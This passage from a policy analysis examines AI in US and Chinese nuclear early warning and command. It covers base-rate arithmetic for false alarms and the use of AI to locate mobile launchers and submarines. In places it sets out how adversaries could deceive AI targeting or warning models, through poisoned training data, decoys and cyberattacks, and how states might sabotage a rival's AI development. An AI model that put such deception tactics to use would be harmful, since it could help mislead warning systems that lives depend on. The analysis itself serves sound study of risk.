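Suppose a model analyzes an incoming attack, ranks three possible responses and puts the largest strike first, and the president accepts it after 30 seconds. Under the 2022 policy, an officer would have to help prepare the list, since it is critical to informing the president. Section 1638 would not prohibit this process if the president made the choice and human crews carried it out. It is unclear whether the Senate ban would apply, because a lawyer could argue either that the Pentagon had used AI "for" the decision or that the president had decided and the AI had only advised. The lack of a ban on targeting makes the second reading more likely.

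Section 1638 and the Senate draft would together protect the president's choice and the steps that follow, roughly from the ninth minute of Blair's timeline to the launch. They would leave the first nine minutes, when officers assess the warning and prepare to brief the president, to general standards and to the posture review. The review also has a gap, because the military decides which actions are "critical". Using a model to sort intelligence a week before a crisis might not count as critical, though the model's output could affect how officers read the first warning.

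### The failsafe review

In the defence act for fiscal 2022, Congress told the Pentagon to arrange a separate, independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems that detect and assess attacks. The model for the review was an inquiry that Defense Secretary Dick Cheney commissioned in 1990 and the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick chaired.

The 2022 posture review said this "failsafe" review was meant to find ways to prevent the unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use of a nuclear weapon, including use after a false warning. That aim includes the early steps that section 1638 barely covers. The Pentagon has not published the findings, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the reviewers examined AI, what they recommended or whether anyone acted on it.

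Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a list of weaknesses would help an attacker. The government could still disclose which kinds of systems the reviewers examined, whether they looked at AI outside NC3 that feeds into it, and how many of their recommendations it accepted. Sam Nunn, a former senator who campaigned for the review, wants every nuclear state to conduct one. A government can do so without inspectors or a treaty, which makes such reviews easier to adopt than most forms of arms control.

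### The case for more AI

Supporters of more AI first point to the present system, in which engineers must keep old hardware running alongside new satellites and software for years. AI can help them find faults and intrusions in a network too large for people to watch closely. Even Shanahan, who worries about AI in nuclear command, expects it to be highly valuable in warhead design, weapon safety and security.

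The volume of data is another reason for using AI. In his speech, Kimball quotes a 2021 finding by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, that data usually passes from a sensor through a series of people to a weapon. The commission expected AI to make this chain more like a web, combining data from many sensors and sending the results to people and machines at once. Analysts already miss things because they cannot read everything their sensors collect, so leaving AI out also has risks.

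The most attractive argument for AI is that any minutes software saved in the assessment and the emergency call could give the president more time to decide. That would require a rule reserving those minutes for the president, and none of the public rules contains one. Cotton's promise to "accelerate" decisions suggests a faster process overall instead. A president would also gain far more time by relying on the submarines and waiting than any software could save.

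### The case for less

The chief technical objection is that nobody can test a warning model in the conditions that matter most. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites record 10,000 heat events a year, from space launches to explosions, and that the Pentagon will accept a model that mistakes one event in a million for an attack, or one false alarm a century. By a standard statistical rule, testers would need about three million events without an error to be 95 percent confident that the model meets that requirement. Recording that many real events would take 300 years. Simulation is faster, but it tests only situations its designers have thought of.

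The problem grows when several models work together. Shanahan writes that no current simulation can capture the complexity of the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and that war games are crucial but insufficient. A small error in one model could become an input to another, and a commander could then mistake it for independent confirmation. Liang reports that the Pentagon proposed in 2026 to cut the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds, even as the Senate committee wanted to give that office more AI to test.

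An enemy could also corrupt the data. Shanahan mentions faked recordings of leaders and false information made to distort the indicators that warning analysts watch. In August 2026 Correll called the information environment "a battlespace in its own right" and wanted to protect the information behind military decisions. With more sensors, an attacker would have to deceive more of them, unless a single model merges their data.

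Automation bias would weaken the human check on all these errors. Long reliance on AI could also leave officers less able to do the work themselves. Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton persuaded the Armed Services Committee to include in its draft act a study of how AI affects essential military skills. Shanahan proposes requiring officials to disclose any use of generative AI, which produces text or images, in assessments supporting nuclear options. A president would then know when to ask how the staff had checked the AI, although disclosure would not make it more accurate.

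The case for AI is good in maintenance, network security and message routing, where engineers can check its output against many real results. It is much weaker for judging whether an attack is under way. For the United States, a false alarm that leads to a launch is a worse error than a missed warning, because American submarines could still retaliate after a missed warning. A cautious design would let AI flag reasons to doubt a warning but never raise the official level of confidence by itself. Current public rules neither require nor forbid that design.

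### The view from Beijing

Americans mostly discuss these choices in terms of avoiding accidents, while Chinese writers worry more about what better American sensors and networks could do to China's smaller nuclear force. In *The Underappreciated Risks of Entanglement* (2017), the Chinese scholars Tong Zhao and Li Bin warned that entanglement, in which conventional and nuclear forces share equipment or can threaten each other, could turn a conventional war nuclear without either side intending it. They also wrote that Chinese experts had paid the danger too little attention.

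Strategic Command's plans could deepen that entanglement. In October 2024 General Cotton spoke of AI's potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". American planners may see this as a way to gain more choices short of nuclear war, but Chinese planners could see it as preparation for a conventional strike on China's missiles, with American nuclear weapons in reserve. Networks that serve both conventional and nuclear forces also give China a reason to attack American satellites in a conventional war, and Washington might mistake the loss of a warning satellite for the start of a nuclear attack.

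Golden Dome, the missile shield that Trump ordered in 2025, adds to the suspicion. Correll told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Strategic Command and Space Command were working together on its requirements, including those for the system that warns of and assesses missile attacks. A shield that could not stop a full Chinese attack might still stop the few missiles left after an American first strike. China and Russia jointly called the project "deeply destabilizing" in May 2025. Better warning software, which Washington sees as defensive, therefore looks partly offensive to Beijing.

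Washington could meet the Tsinghua experts' standard for human control, which requires people to confirm at critical points. The 2022 posture review comes close to it. The June 2026 memorandum does not, at least in public, and its opening section accuses America's competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Chinese officials have seen one president withdraw another's ban 19 months after Lima, which gives them another reason to distrust American proposals. A ban passed by Congress would be harder to reverse and might reassure them more, though the Senate's draft would cover only the decision that both countries have already promised to leave to people.

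## China's early-warning system and its policy on AI in nuclear forces

China is acquiring the means to launch its missiles before an incoming attack lands, an option the United States has had for decades. This gives China more use for AI, because launching on warning requires interpreting sensor data within minutes, which is unnecessary for a government that plans to wait for the explosions. Chinese military engineers are studying how machine learning could help.

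### No first use and a force on low alert

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (November 2025) renewed the promise, "at any time and under any circumstances", and also promised to keep China's nuclear forces at the minimum that national security requires. Kristensen and colleagues, who track nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, point out that China has never defined that minimum.

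China's low readiness in peacetime has made the promise easier to believe. Most of its warheads are kept away from the missiles, in regional depots and a hardened central store in the Qinling mountains. *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' national report of April 2026, describes the normal state of China's forces as "a moderate level of alert". The Central Military Commission raises the alert when the country is under nuclear threat.

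Kristensen and colleagues summarise analysts' reconstruction of the steps from there to a launch. Missile bases first speed up their preparations and tighten security, then move to maximum readiness along with their air defences and ground crews. Designated base commanders next receive authority to launch, but may use it only when a formal order arrives from the commission. A preparatory order sets the timing and sends mobile launchers to their sites, and the formal order then releases the weapons.

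A false alarm cannot lead to an immediate nuclear launch while the warheads are in storage. The danger is greater in a crisis, once the commission has raised the alert level and crews have fitted warheads to missiles.

### Early-warning counterstrike

American officials think China wants to be able to fire much sooner. They call this "early warning counterstrike", a translation of a Chinese military phrase that means roughly the same as launch on warning. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), China probably made progress towards this capability in 2024 and will keep training for it through the rest of the decade.

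The system begins with infrared satellites. China launched two more in 2024 and early 2025, which probably brought the total to five. They can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars then pick up the missile thousands of kilometres away and can probably confirm the satellite detection. If a missile took 15 minutes to arrive, an alert received four minutes after launch would leave 11 minutes to assess the warning, reach the leadership, decide, send the order and launch.

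China's new silos make it more important to launch quickly. Since 2020 China has built 320 of them for solid-fuel missiles in three northern desert fields, at Yumen, Hami and Yulin. Mobile launchers can be hidden, but an enemy knows where every silo is, so China may have to launch the missiles in them before an attack arrives. The U.S. Department of Defense reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos, and that in December 2024 its forces fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. In a 2021 exercise that Kristensen and colleagues describe, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. Its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation, though the Chinese report of the exercise did not specify whether the unit was nuclear.

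These facts establish that China is building the option to launch on warning, but not that it has adopted the policy. Kristensen and colleagues argue that a government could want the same equipment so that it can disperse its forces and fire quickly if it must, without committing itself to launch on warning. They also note that Washington and Moscow operate the same kind of force and call it stabilising. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), from CGSR, a research centre at the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California, finds continuity in no first use but growing Chinese interest in early-warning counterstrike and tactical nuclear weapons. Liang's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (2026) compares the same official promises with the American reports of filled silos.

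The best evidence of a change in policy would be warheads on the silo missiles in peacetime, but outsiders cannot see them. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's count of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 to the new silos, and those warheads may still be in storage. The Pentagon's assessments are of limited help. Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official, praises much of its annual report in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* but says the Pentagon has historically been bad at judging the growth of China's arsenal.

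Launching on warning also changes what no first use means, because the promise then depends partly on the quality of the sensors and of the people or software interpreting them. China could say it had kept its promise if the enemy had in fact fired first, but if the warning was false, China would have started a nuclear war while believing that it was retaliating.

### Published research and fielded systems

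Chinese engineers publish a good deal about missile warning. Richter and Tom (2026) reviewed this work for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. Researchers linked to China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Others, from units tied to a missile test complex at Korla in Xinjiang, designed a system that merges readings from several sensors to recognise ballistic missiles faster and with more automation. Saalman adds that the academy has reportedly worked on using AI to predict the course of hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre in flight.

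A journal article shows that someone worked on a method, but it doesn't show that a warning centre uses it. A contract is somewhat better evidence, but it can also be misread. In 2020 the Strategic Support Force, then the branch for space and cyber operations, reportedly ordered an AI "early warning" platform from a company called EverSec, but Saalman's description makes clear that it was meant to warn of cyber threats, not missiles.

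China uses some AI for military or military-related purposes, but none of the following systems warns of nuclear attack or carries launch orders. In 2022 China put AI on its commercial Jilin-1 satellite, which reportedly identified small objects with 95 percent precision. The armed forces use the language model DeepSeek for non-combat support. Researchers in the Strategic Support Force connected an experimental military AI to two commercial language models, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to teach it about unpredictable human enemies.

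Saalman is more tentative about the nuclear forces themselves. She writes that AI "has the potential" to improve missile guidance and that two bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion" in their decision aids. Chinese discussions of AI do not mention China's submarine-launched missiles. Her survey supports the view that China is researching AI for missile warning and using AI in neighbouring fields, but it does not confirm any AI system inside China's nuclear warning or command. The study of Chinese military procurement requests is consistent with this, as it found none for nuclear decisions. Neither source could rule out a secret programme.

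Chinese experts disagree about whether AI belongs in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which includes early warning. Saalman cites a 2018 Tsinghua study by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng, who argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when rivals distrust each other. A scholar at Dalian Maritime University wrote in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and misjudgement less likely. Lu Chuanying, a specialist in cyberspace governance, worries that leaders will doubt the output of opaque systems in an emergency. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies described in April 2025 several ways AI in NC3 would increase the risk of nuclear escalation. The foundation also judges that moving towards launch on warning gives Beijing more reason to use AI to analyse warning data.

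The technical literature has leaned towards speed and catching every attack. In 2018 Saalman reviewed 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI and found that their main concern was false negatives, meaning real attacks that a system misses. American analysts worried more about false alarms. Richter and Tom add that a Chinese military source praised the head of a research office in the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

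### One verdict from many sensors

China now has both infrared satellites and radars, so it could follow the American rule that two independent sources must confirm an attack. Richter and Tom think it probably does not, because Chinese researchers concentrate on technical fixes for false alarms and rarely discuss procedural ones. This evidence is fairly weak, since engineers mostly write about technical problems and a government as secretive as China's would be unlikely to publish such rules. Richter and Tom also say the question is hard to judge with high confidence.

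Richter and Tom's point about merging data is stronger. A fused system can cancel out noise in one sensor and keep working if another fails, but its sources are no longer independent. The same would be true of a merged American system. Separate algorithms for each type of sensor would reassure Richter and Tom, as would evidence that people use the fused result only as advice and also check the original sensor data.

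### What an alarm would mean

A warning system can be very accurate and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000. The system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. The chance that an alarm means a real attack is the share of all alarms that come from attacks:

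(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

The answer is about 9 percent. The reason is easier to see if we count the alarms over a million such days, 100 of which would bring an attack.

| False-alarm rate | Attacks detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm means attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 1,000 | 99 | about 1,000 | about 9% |
| 1 day in 100,000 | 99 | about 10 | about 91% |

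Cutting false alarms a hundredfold makes an alarm usually right instead of usually wrong. Catching every attack instead of 99 percent of them would hardly change the first row. Research aimed mainly at reducing missed attacks therefore does little to help a leader decide whether to believe an alarm.

The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If the daily chance were 1 in a million, an alarm from the poorer system would be real about 0.1 percent of the time. In a crisis with a daily chance of 1 in 100, it would be real about 91 percent of the time. But a crisis would probably also produce more false alarms. If false alarms also came on 1 day in 100, that figure would fall to 50 percent. Nobody can measure the chance of attack on a particular day, so leaders who already expect war will be more likely to believe an alarm.

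The same arithmetic shows what a second sensor adds. Suppose the satellites and the radars each raise a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, independently, and each detects 99 percent of attacks. Both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days, and with the original 1-in-10,000 chance of attack, a joint alarm would be right about 99 percent of the time. If a shared model instead carried one in ten of the satellites' false alarms over to the radar reading, joint false alarms would be a hundred times more common. A joint alarm would then be right only about half the time, but it would look the same on the screen.

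### Why nobody can measure the false-alarm rate

China's warning models are hard to test for the same statistical reason as American ones. Confirming that a model raises no more than one false alarm in 100,000 days would take more than 800 years of testing without one. Replaying old sensor data is quicker, but it mostly tests the models on ordinary days.

A crisis would create conditions that an early-warning system does not face in normal operation. Each side might jam the other's sensors, break into its networks or attack its satellites. Conventional missiles would produce heat signals that the system would have to distinguish from those of nuclear missiles. Staging such a crisis as a test would be dangerous because the other side might respond, and warning the other side beforehand would make the test unrealistic. Real crises are too few and too varied to provide a reliable error rate.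 When engineers replace the software, the old record no longer fully describes the system in use.

Neither the United States nor China has warning data from a nuclear attack. The United States has decades of other warning data, including the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. China has a newer satellite network and a shorter record, so its engineers and officers learn partly from other countries' mistakes. Richter and Tom report that a 2021 article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, cited false alarms from 1980 and 1983 to argue against automatic retaliation. In the 1983 case, Soviet satellites falsely detected American missiles, and the officer on duty judged the warning to be false.

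A country does not have to rely on an unknown rate if it can safely wait. Kristensen and colleagues argue that China can, because its launchers are in tunnels across vast mountain areas and no enemy could destroy them all. That argument would reassure Beijing less if American sensors became able to find mobile missiles.

### Why the Communist Party keeps control central

The Chinese Communist Party has domestic reasons to keep nuclear weapons under the control of a few people. China's armed forces answer to the Party, and Xi Jinping heads both the Party and the Central Military Commission. If a machine or a regional commander could start a nuclear war, the Party's leader would lose his most important power. This makes Beijing's opposition to automatic launch more credible than if it rested on diplomacy alone.

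Recent purges suggest that Xi does not fully trust the people beneath him either. In 2023 he replaced the Rocket Force's commander and its political commissar, the officer responsible for Party control, with men from the navy and air force. The U.S. Department of Defense thinks he probably wanted loyal outsiders. By the time the department compiled its report, eight of the 42 military members chosen for the Party's Central Committee in 2022 had lost their places or come under investigation. Corruption had also left equipment faulty, including missile silo lids.

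Kristensen and colleagues think the purges make it unlikely that the leadership would hand warheads to the military in normal times. Withholding warheads guards against unauthorised launch, but it conflicts with early-warning counterstrike, which works only if crews have armed missiles ready. Xi's choice between faster readiness and tighter custody therefore depends on how much he trusts his officers.

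Distrust of officers could push China's leaders towards AI as well as away from automatic launch. In March 2024 He Weidong, then a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, complained of poor equipment and of false reports to its leaders. A year later he was reportedly in detention. A leader who suspects his officers of lying might prefer software that brings sensor data straight to him. This is conjecture. Such a system would keep a human in control but remove the analysts who might catch its mistakes.

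### Official policy from 2021 to 2026

China first set out its position on military AI in December 2021, in a paper on weapons in general. It told a UN conference on conventional weapons that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. Saalman notes that the paper did not specify which systems were relevant. In October 2023 the Foreign Ministry used its Global AI Governance Initiative to ask all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent and responsible with military AI. The Lima statement of November 2024 was more specific because it referred to the decision to use nuclear weapons.

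A year later, the government returned to the broader wording in its November 2025 white paper, calling for humans to take "ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to stay under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". Saalman takes the change as a sign of continuing ambiguity. The new wording need not be a retreat, since nuclear weapons could easily count as relevant and Beijing has not withdrawn Xi's statement. The stated purpose is more revealing, because it does not cover a mistaken launch that China's leader authorises after a false alarm. The government's April 2026 report has a similar emphasis. In its passages on command and safety, the government promises strict execution of the commission's orders and protection against unauthorised or accidental launches, but does not mention AI.

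China's 2025 white paper on arms control gave AI a more prominent place in the country's arms control policy. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, the 1995 and 2005 editions dealt mainly with weapons and forces, while the 2025 edition has a full chapter on fields such as space, cyberspace and AI. In that chapter, China's State Council Information Office proposes that the United Nations play the central role in making rules for these fields. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, expects China to take a more active part in arms control as a result of this greater prominence. He writes that Chinese strategists worry about new technologies entangling different areas of military competition.

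The Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control presents these positions abroad. Its director-general, Sun Xiaobo, spoke for China at a 2025 meeting to prepare for the review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*. The ministry also posts several of its AI policy papers in the department's section of its website. But the Central Military Commission and the forces under it, not the department, command the missiles and run the warning centres. China has not publicly explained how it turns its diplomats' promise of human control into instructions for the engineers who design a warning system. The United States has written some rules of that kind, though they contain little detail on the warning stage.

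Chinese scholars have been more specific. In June 2026 Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University called a complete ban on AI in NC3 "unrealistic" in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). He proposes dividing nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, assessing the risk at each, and looking for red lines that both countries could accept. This method would cover the warning stage, which the Lima sentence leaves out. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, likewise argues that the difficulty goes beyond "controlling the button", because militaries embed AI at many points in large systems of people and machines.

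It would also require each country to describe how it handles a warning. This is hard for Beijing because, as the weaker side, China developed an arms control tradition that values secrecy and puts building military capability ahead of reassuring others, as Wu (2025) explains in *Keeping Pace with the Times*. In May 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated that openness about nuclear weapons should be voluntary and should not compromise national security. Beijing also refuses to join nuclear arms talks with Washington and Moscow while its arsenal is so much smaller than theirs. A modest disclosure might still be possible. If China announced that two independent kinds of sensor must agree before it treats a warning as real, it would reveal little about either sensor, and the American version of that rule is already public.

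## AI that could find missile launchers and submarines

China can safely wait out a doubtful warning of attack only while an enemy cannot find its mobile launchers. AI that helped find them could upset strategic stability even if it had no role in launch decisions. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), as nuclear weapons become easier to find, nuclear powers move closer to hair-trigger alert and must take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously.

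Strategists call an attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons "counterforce". Its usual purpose is damage limitation, which means reducing the harm the enemy can do in return. Glaser and Fetter (2016) examined whether the United States should keep this ability against China, a choice they consider central to American nuclear strategy. Washington has avoided saying whether it accepts that each country can destroy the other. They quote one Chinese reaction that if Washington cannot answer so simple a question, "something must be seriously wrong in the relationship".

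### From satellite to interceptor

Satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals probably already give the United States more information on mobile launchers than its analysts can review, according to Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who discussed AI and deterrence on the podcast 80,000 Hours in March 2026. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so engineers could train a recognition model on public photographs and on what they know of the vehicles' weight and speed. The model would pick out likely launchers and reduce the area that an attacker would have to search and bombard in a disarming attack.

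The attacker must then keep track of each launcher. Suppose a launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour across open country, and one warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres. A minute after the last sighting, the launcher is within one kilometre of that spot, so one warhead is enough. After 15 minutes, roughly the flight time of a missile from a nearby submarine, it could be anywhere within 15 kilometres, and covering that area would take at least 25 warheads. Roads limit where the launcher can go, but a sighting is still of little use unless sensors follow the launcher until the weapon arrives and the weapon can correct its course.

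Silos don't move, so the attacker needs only accuracy. According to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. If each shot were independent, it would have taken about 25 of the 1985 warheads to match one 2017 warhead's chance of destroying a silo.

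Submarines are the hardest to find, though China's are easier to find than America's. China keeps one of its six missile submarines on patrol at all times, according to *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. These submarines are far noisier than American or Russian ones, and allied forces could probably confine them to protected waters near China, from which their missiles could not reach most of the United States.

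The attacker could use conventional weapons against some targets. In June 2025 Israel combined years of intelligence work, smuggled drones and precision weapons to hunt Iran's mobile launchers. Israel claims to have destroyed 120 of them, a third of the force. That is impressive for a conventional campaign, but most of the launchers survived, so it fell far short of what a disarming strike would require. China is also much larger than Iran, its silo fields lie beyond the range of many American cruise missiles, and the United States could not count on controlling the air above them.

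An attacker could also prevent retaliation by stopping the launch order from arriving. Chinese military researchers cited in China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* worry that AI-assisted cyberattacks could paralyse nuclear systems too quickly for anyone to identify the attacker. Winter-Levy considers such attacks the most plausible way for AI to weaken a command system, and the hardest to assess. An attacker could not test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and a replica would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a secret system.

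Missile defence, such as the planned Golden Dome shield, would have to deal with whatever survived.

### A hundred launchers

Kristensen and colleagues count about 130 mobile launchers for China's intercontinental missiles. In a simplified example with 100 launchers, an attack with a 95 percent chance of destroying each one would leave five on average. If each launcher's fate is independent of the others, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95 to the 100th power, or about 0.6 percent. More than 99 in 100 such attacks would therefore leave China with at least one of these launchers.

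Raising the probability of destroying each launcher to 0.99 cuts the average number of survivors to one and lifts the chance of complete success to about 37 percent. A 90 percent chance of complete success would require a probability of about 0.999 for each launcher. Small gains in tracking matter a great deal when tracking is already very good, which is also when they are hardest to achieve.

Missile defence can produce the same gain. Suppose each surviving launcher fires one warhead and interceptors stop 80 percent of warheads. If all 100 launchers fired, 20 warheads would get through, a catastrophe for the United States. If an attack first destroyed 95 percent of the launchers, each of the original 100 warheads would have only a 1 percent chance of landing (0.05 × 0.2), and the chance that none landed would again be about 37 percent. This is partly why even a limited shield worries Chinese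 planners.

Independence is a doubtful assumption, especially if one AI model identifies every target. A trick that fools the model in one valley may fool it everywhere. Suppose the model works nine times in ten, and the attack then has a 0.99 probability of destroying each launcher. In the tenth case, Chinese deception defeats the model and the probability falls to 0.59, but the average is still 0.95.

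| How the attack fails | Average survivors | Chance that none survives | Worst plausible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, at 0.95 | 5 | about 0.6% | about 10 survive |
| Independently, at 0.99 | 1 | about 37% | 3 or 4 survive |
| Partly together, averaging 0.95 | 5 | about 33% | 1 time in 10, about 41 survive |
| All together, averaging 0.95 | 5 | 95% | 1 time in 20, all 100 survive |

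Shared failures make complete success much more likely but make the bad outcome far worse. Both governments should worry about them, because China cannot assume that a few launchers will always survive by luck, and the United States cannot learn from an average success rate whether its attack would leave five launchers or 41. Nobody can test a disarming strike on the real force beforehand. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

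### How much retaliation China can count on

*The New Era of Counterforce*, a 2017 paper by the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, made the best-known case that such attacks were becoming feasible. States protect nuclear forces by hardening them, hiding them and having many of them. Lieber and Press argue that accurate weapons defeat hardening and that better sensors make hiding less effective. Large cuts in arsenals since the Cold War have weakened the protection that numbers provide. They concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.

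Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas replied in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for their judgment about American missile submarines. The objection is a serious problem for a general theory of a new era, but it does not refute the argument about silos and has little bearing on China's smaller, noisier submarine fleet.

China may never have had the secure retaliation that deterrence in theory requires. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang of Renmin University in Beijing modelled a Soviet first strike on China in 1984 and American ones in 2000 and 2010, and found Chinese retaliation "far from assured" in all three cases. He inferred that China's standard for effective deterrence was very low. In an earlier paper, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, he argued that China relied on its enemy not being confident of complete success. In the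 launcher calculation, that could mean China felt safe at 0.95 and perhaps even at 0.99, because no sane leader would risk cities on a 37 percent chance of complete success. China's current build-up may mean that its leaders now want a wider margin.

CSIS reran Wu's model for 2025 and 2035 and found that China's build-up had given it less protection than the number of new missiles suggests. None of today's silos would survive an accurate American nuclear strike, and by 2035 at most two or three silo-based missiles would. Mobile launchers in their peacetime garrisons would also be vulnerable. Even if China had dispersed them on high alert, an attack in the 2030s could leave 22 or fewer, with under 30 working warheads. Supporters of American missile defence think a future system should be able to stop an attack of about that size.

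These results depend heavily on the chance of detecting each launcher, which CSIS took from Wu's 2020 study. AI would affect the results through that chance, and nobody outside government has good data on it. CSIS considers the mission very difficult. The United States would have to hold back perhaps half its deployed arsenal to deter Russia, and a strike on China would use up too many of the remaining warheads.

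### Decoys, movement and deception

China would try to keep American software from locating its launchers. Crews can move them at night or under cloud, park them under bridges and in tunnels, cover roads with netting, and build decoys. If China placed 100 real launchers among 300 convincing fakes, an attacker who could not tell them apart would have four times as many targets to strike. The United States may not have enough warheads to strike them all, and China could build the decoys with some trucks and sheet metal.

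Radar satellites see through cloud and darkness, so they could counter some of these tricks. The Tsinghua scholar Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American radar constellation could follow Chinese launchers persistently, though he also thought the launchers were not guaranteed to survive against an arsenal as large as America's. Thomas MacDonald's MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, found that cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat radar tracking from space. In a crisis China could also attack the satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage, although that would be dangerous.

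Machine learning is especially vulnerable to deception because the side hiding its weapons controls much of the training data. If China knows that satellites are watching an exercise, it can have launchers drive in unusual ways so that the model learns the wrong patterns. The researcher Edward Geist expects AI to help the side that hides. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his view that AI could act as a "fog of war machine" and so preserve nuclear deterrence.

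The dispute over submarines is similar. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), a study from Australia's National Security College, suggested that the task of staying hidden might become "insuperable". Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, reviewed the technologies in that debate and found that the only one that improves detection is AI that processes sounds picked up by passive sonar, which listens without sending out pulses. He calls the gain evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

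Submarines are hard to find partly because seawater blocks radar and a quiet submarine makes little noise compared with ships and waves. An algorithm set to catch fainter sounds will also raise more false alarms. Stefanick (2025) adds in *Undersea nuclear forces* that China keeps its submarines in nearby seas, where it can lay sensors and mines and send ships and aircraft against intruders. The same AI would therefore help China detect American attack submarines sooner than it would help Americans track Chinese ones. The US Navy also has fewer attack submarines to search with, 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985.

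The CSIS and Stefanick studies mostly measure different things about Chinese submarines, although they seem to disagree. A submarine may be safe in guarded waters and still be too far away to hit Washington.

### What a large AI lead could buy

Most of these objections assume roughly present-day technology. The strongest opposing case comes from *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), which argues that disarming strikes have been physically possible but too expensive. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead could then afford dense networks of radar and laser satellites, swarms of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, all at once.

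His measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of defeating it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so defence loses. If AI cut the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000, defence would win easily. But he forecasts a tenfold saving, which would make the two prices equal before the attacker added cheap decoys.

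Even a tenfold saving looks optimistic on Pimpale's own figures. At two commercial launch companies he examines, research accounts for 28 to 48 percent of spending and overheads for about 21 or 22 percent. If AI made both free, 31 to 51 percent of the cost would remain, so prices would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and components. He gives reasons to expect some of it, such as the large share of engineering work in component prices and the costly paperwork of defence contracts.

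Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that even great technical progress would make a leader confident enough to strike. The attacker would have to find every submarine and launcher at the same moment, and a single missed submarine could ruin the plan. Missile defences take years to build, giving the other side time to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani do allow that AI might invent detection methods nobody has thought of, or that progress might be too fast for the weaker side to adapt. These possibilities also make Sanchez's forecast less reassuring, since he assessed the technologies already under discussion.

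AI could undermine stability without complete success at finding launchers and submarines. Pimpale points out that governments may expand their arsenals and rely more on launch on warning as soon as they believe a rival is heading for that capability. Some Chinese analysts already reason this way. China Brief cites a Shanghai institute's view that AI-assisted counterforce raises the requirements for a strong deterrent and will drive China to make its missiles more mobile and better at penetrating defences. Other Chinese experts are less worried, noting that drones cannot break reinforced silos or search enough of the sea.

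### Sabotage before the lead arrives

A country that feared losing its deterrent to a rival's AI might attack the AI first. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argued that no great power would let a rival turn an AI lead into lasting dominance. They expected states to threaten sabotage, from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres, and proposed turning those threats into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

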